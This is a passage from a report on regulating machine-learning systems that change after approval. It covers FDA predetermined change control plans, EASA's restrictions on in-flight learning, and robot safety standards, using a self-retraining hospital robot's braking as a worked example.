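The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed procedure for approving changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers medical devices with AI. The maker submits a plan describing the changes with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both together. After approval, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one.

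The first part of the plan describes the intended changes. Under the guidance, these should be specific, testable by the maker, and within the device's intended use. The second part explains how the maker will develop, validate and introduce the changes, including what data it will use, how it will retrain the model, and what results a new version must achieve. In the third part, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

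Under the guidance, the maker also has to state whether a change will happen automatically or with human involvement, and whether it will be the same on every device or differ by site or patient. For local changes, the maker describes the conditions that justify them. The guidance therefore allows automatic and device-specific updates in principle, but the maker needs a way to validate them on each device without an engineer present.

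An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in 2020. The software guides medical staff as they move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The FDA's 2021 action plan for medical AI software highlighted the maker's use of a predetermined plan for future changes. A person holds the probe, so the authorisation is not a precedent for a machine that changes its own movements.

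A robot that only carries linen would not normally be a medical device in the United States, so this procedure would not apply to it. The patient-carrying version probably would be one. Its maker might not need a plan for estimation within fixed limits, because the FDA reviewed the deceleration measurement as part of the original device and the formula never changes. However, the recommendations cover modifications to a device and do not define exactly what separates a modification from normal operation.

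Nightly retraining would need a plan, and its changes would be automatic and local. The plan's description of the changes could limit braking distance to between 0.86 and 1.43 metres. Its method could require test stops from full speed, with the robot halting at least 20 centimetres before a marked line. Its impact assessment would have to cover what happens when a technician fits new wheels to a robot that has spent months learning to brake with worn ones.

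The amount of testing is the main difficulty. Forty such robots in a hospital would produce 40 new versions a night, or 14,600 a year. By the calculation in the previous section, 300 stops without a failure support a claim that a version fails less than 1% of the time. At one stop a minute, that takes each robot five hours a night and wears down its wheels. A maker would probably retrain the robots less often, or have them learn only a small correction that needs less evidence.

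The plan does not cover every later change. The FDA's guidance explains which modifications still require a new submission and includes a decision flowchart (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the patient-carrying robot began learning to climb ramps, the braking plan would not cover that change.

### Aviation and models that learn in flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, provides no route to approval for a model that continues to train in flight. It is designed around offline learning, in which the developer finishes training and freezes the model before approval. The paper is guidance for companies that intend to seek approval and is not yet binding.

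The guidance replaces part of the usual software evidence with "learning assurance". Developers can trace conventional aviation software to written requirements, but they can't do this for the individual weights in a neural network. They instead have to show that their training data are correct and representative, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model works on new data and under all foreseeable conditions. Online learning would undermine much of this evidence, because the model would learn from whatever the aircraft encountered and would no longer be the one the developers tested.

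EASA's stated reasons for caution concern learned systems in general. It has little operational experience with its own guidance, and for the most critical uses it lacks accepted ways of meeting some of the objectives. It will therefore initially exclude supervised learning from its two highest software assurance levels and accept unsupervised learning only at a low level. It leaves reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the online learning in this report, to a later issue of the guidance. In a 2026 discussion paper published by the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA adds that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and changes in operating context, and cites this as one reason for assurance throughout a system's life. These reasons apply more strongly to a model that updates itself.

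EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's technical requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that this first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, and that a second proposal was due in 2026. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the agency's programme for 2024 to 2027 also includes a third issue of the concept paper. The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account in future aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 15(4), so the rules will eventually have to address feedback loops, even if they do so by prohibiting learning in flight.

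EASA does not regulate hospital robots, but the same braking software could run on an aircraft's wheels. The version with a fixed formula contains no machine learning, so existing methods for aviation software would apply. If a frozen network estimated the deceleration, the developer would need learning assurance. EASA would not initially accept the network if a braking failure was serious enough to require one of the top two assurance levels. The guidance would not cover the version that retrains its weights every night. Its developer could still collect data from the aircraft, train a new version centrally and seek approval for it as a design change.

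Neural-Fly, the drone controller from the section on flight control, falls between these cases. Its network is frozen, but a small set of coefficients changes throughout the flight. An engineer could describe this as ordinary adaptive control with a stability proof, while a regulator could argue that the learned features and the coefficients together form a model that adapts in operation. It isn't clear which description applies under the guidance.

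### Robot safety standards

Standards could fill many of these gaps, because laws usually leave technical detail to them. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. The main revisions clarify the requirements for safety-related control systems, add cybersecurity and bring in rules for robots that work beside people. They do not include a procedure for approving a policy that changes in service.

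ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report, explains how to include machine learning in a machinery risk assessment when the learned function acts within specified limits. It does not cover safety systems that use AI, such as safety sensors, or machines designed to act beyond such limits. It therefore helps with a robot that learns delivery routes, but not with one that learns to brake for people.

Standards work on humanoids concentrates on how to stop them safely rather than on changes after approval. The ISO 25785-1 project covers industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including legged ones. Standards for conventional robots often rely on cutting the power in an emergency, which makes a humanoid fall over. A standard for these robots has to define a safe stop before anyone can judge whether a learned change has made stopping less safe.

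The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until suitable harmonised standards exist, makers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. Under the Omnibus, high-risk AI in machinery that meets harmonised standards written for the AI Act will be presumed to satisfy the corresponding machinery requirements until the machinery sector has its own standards. This presumption depends on the AI Act standards being ready, and the Omnibus cites their late preparation as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.
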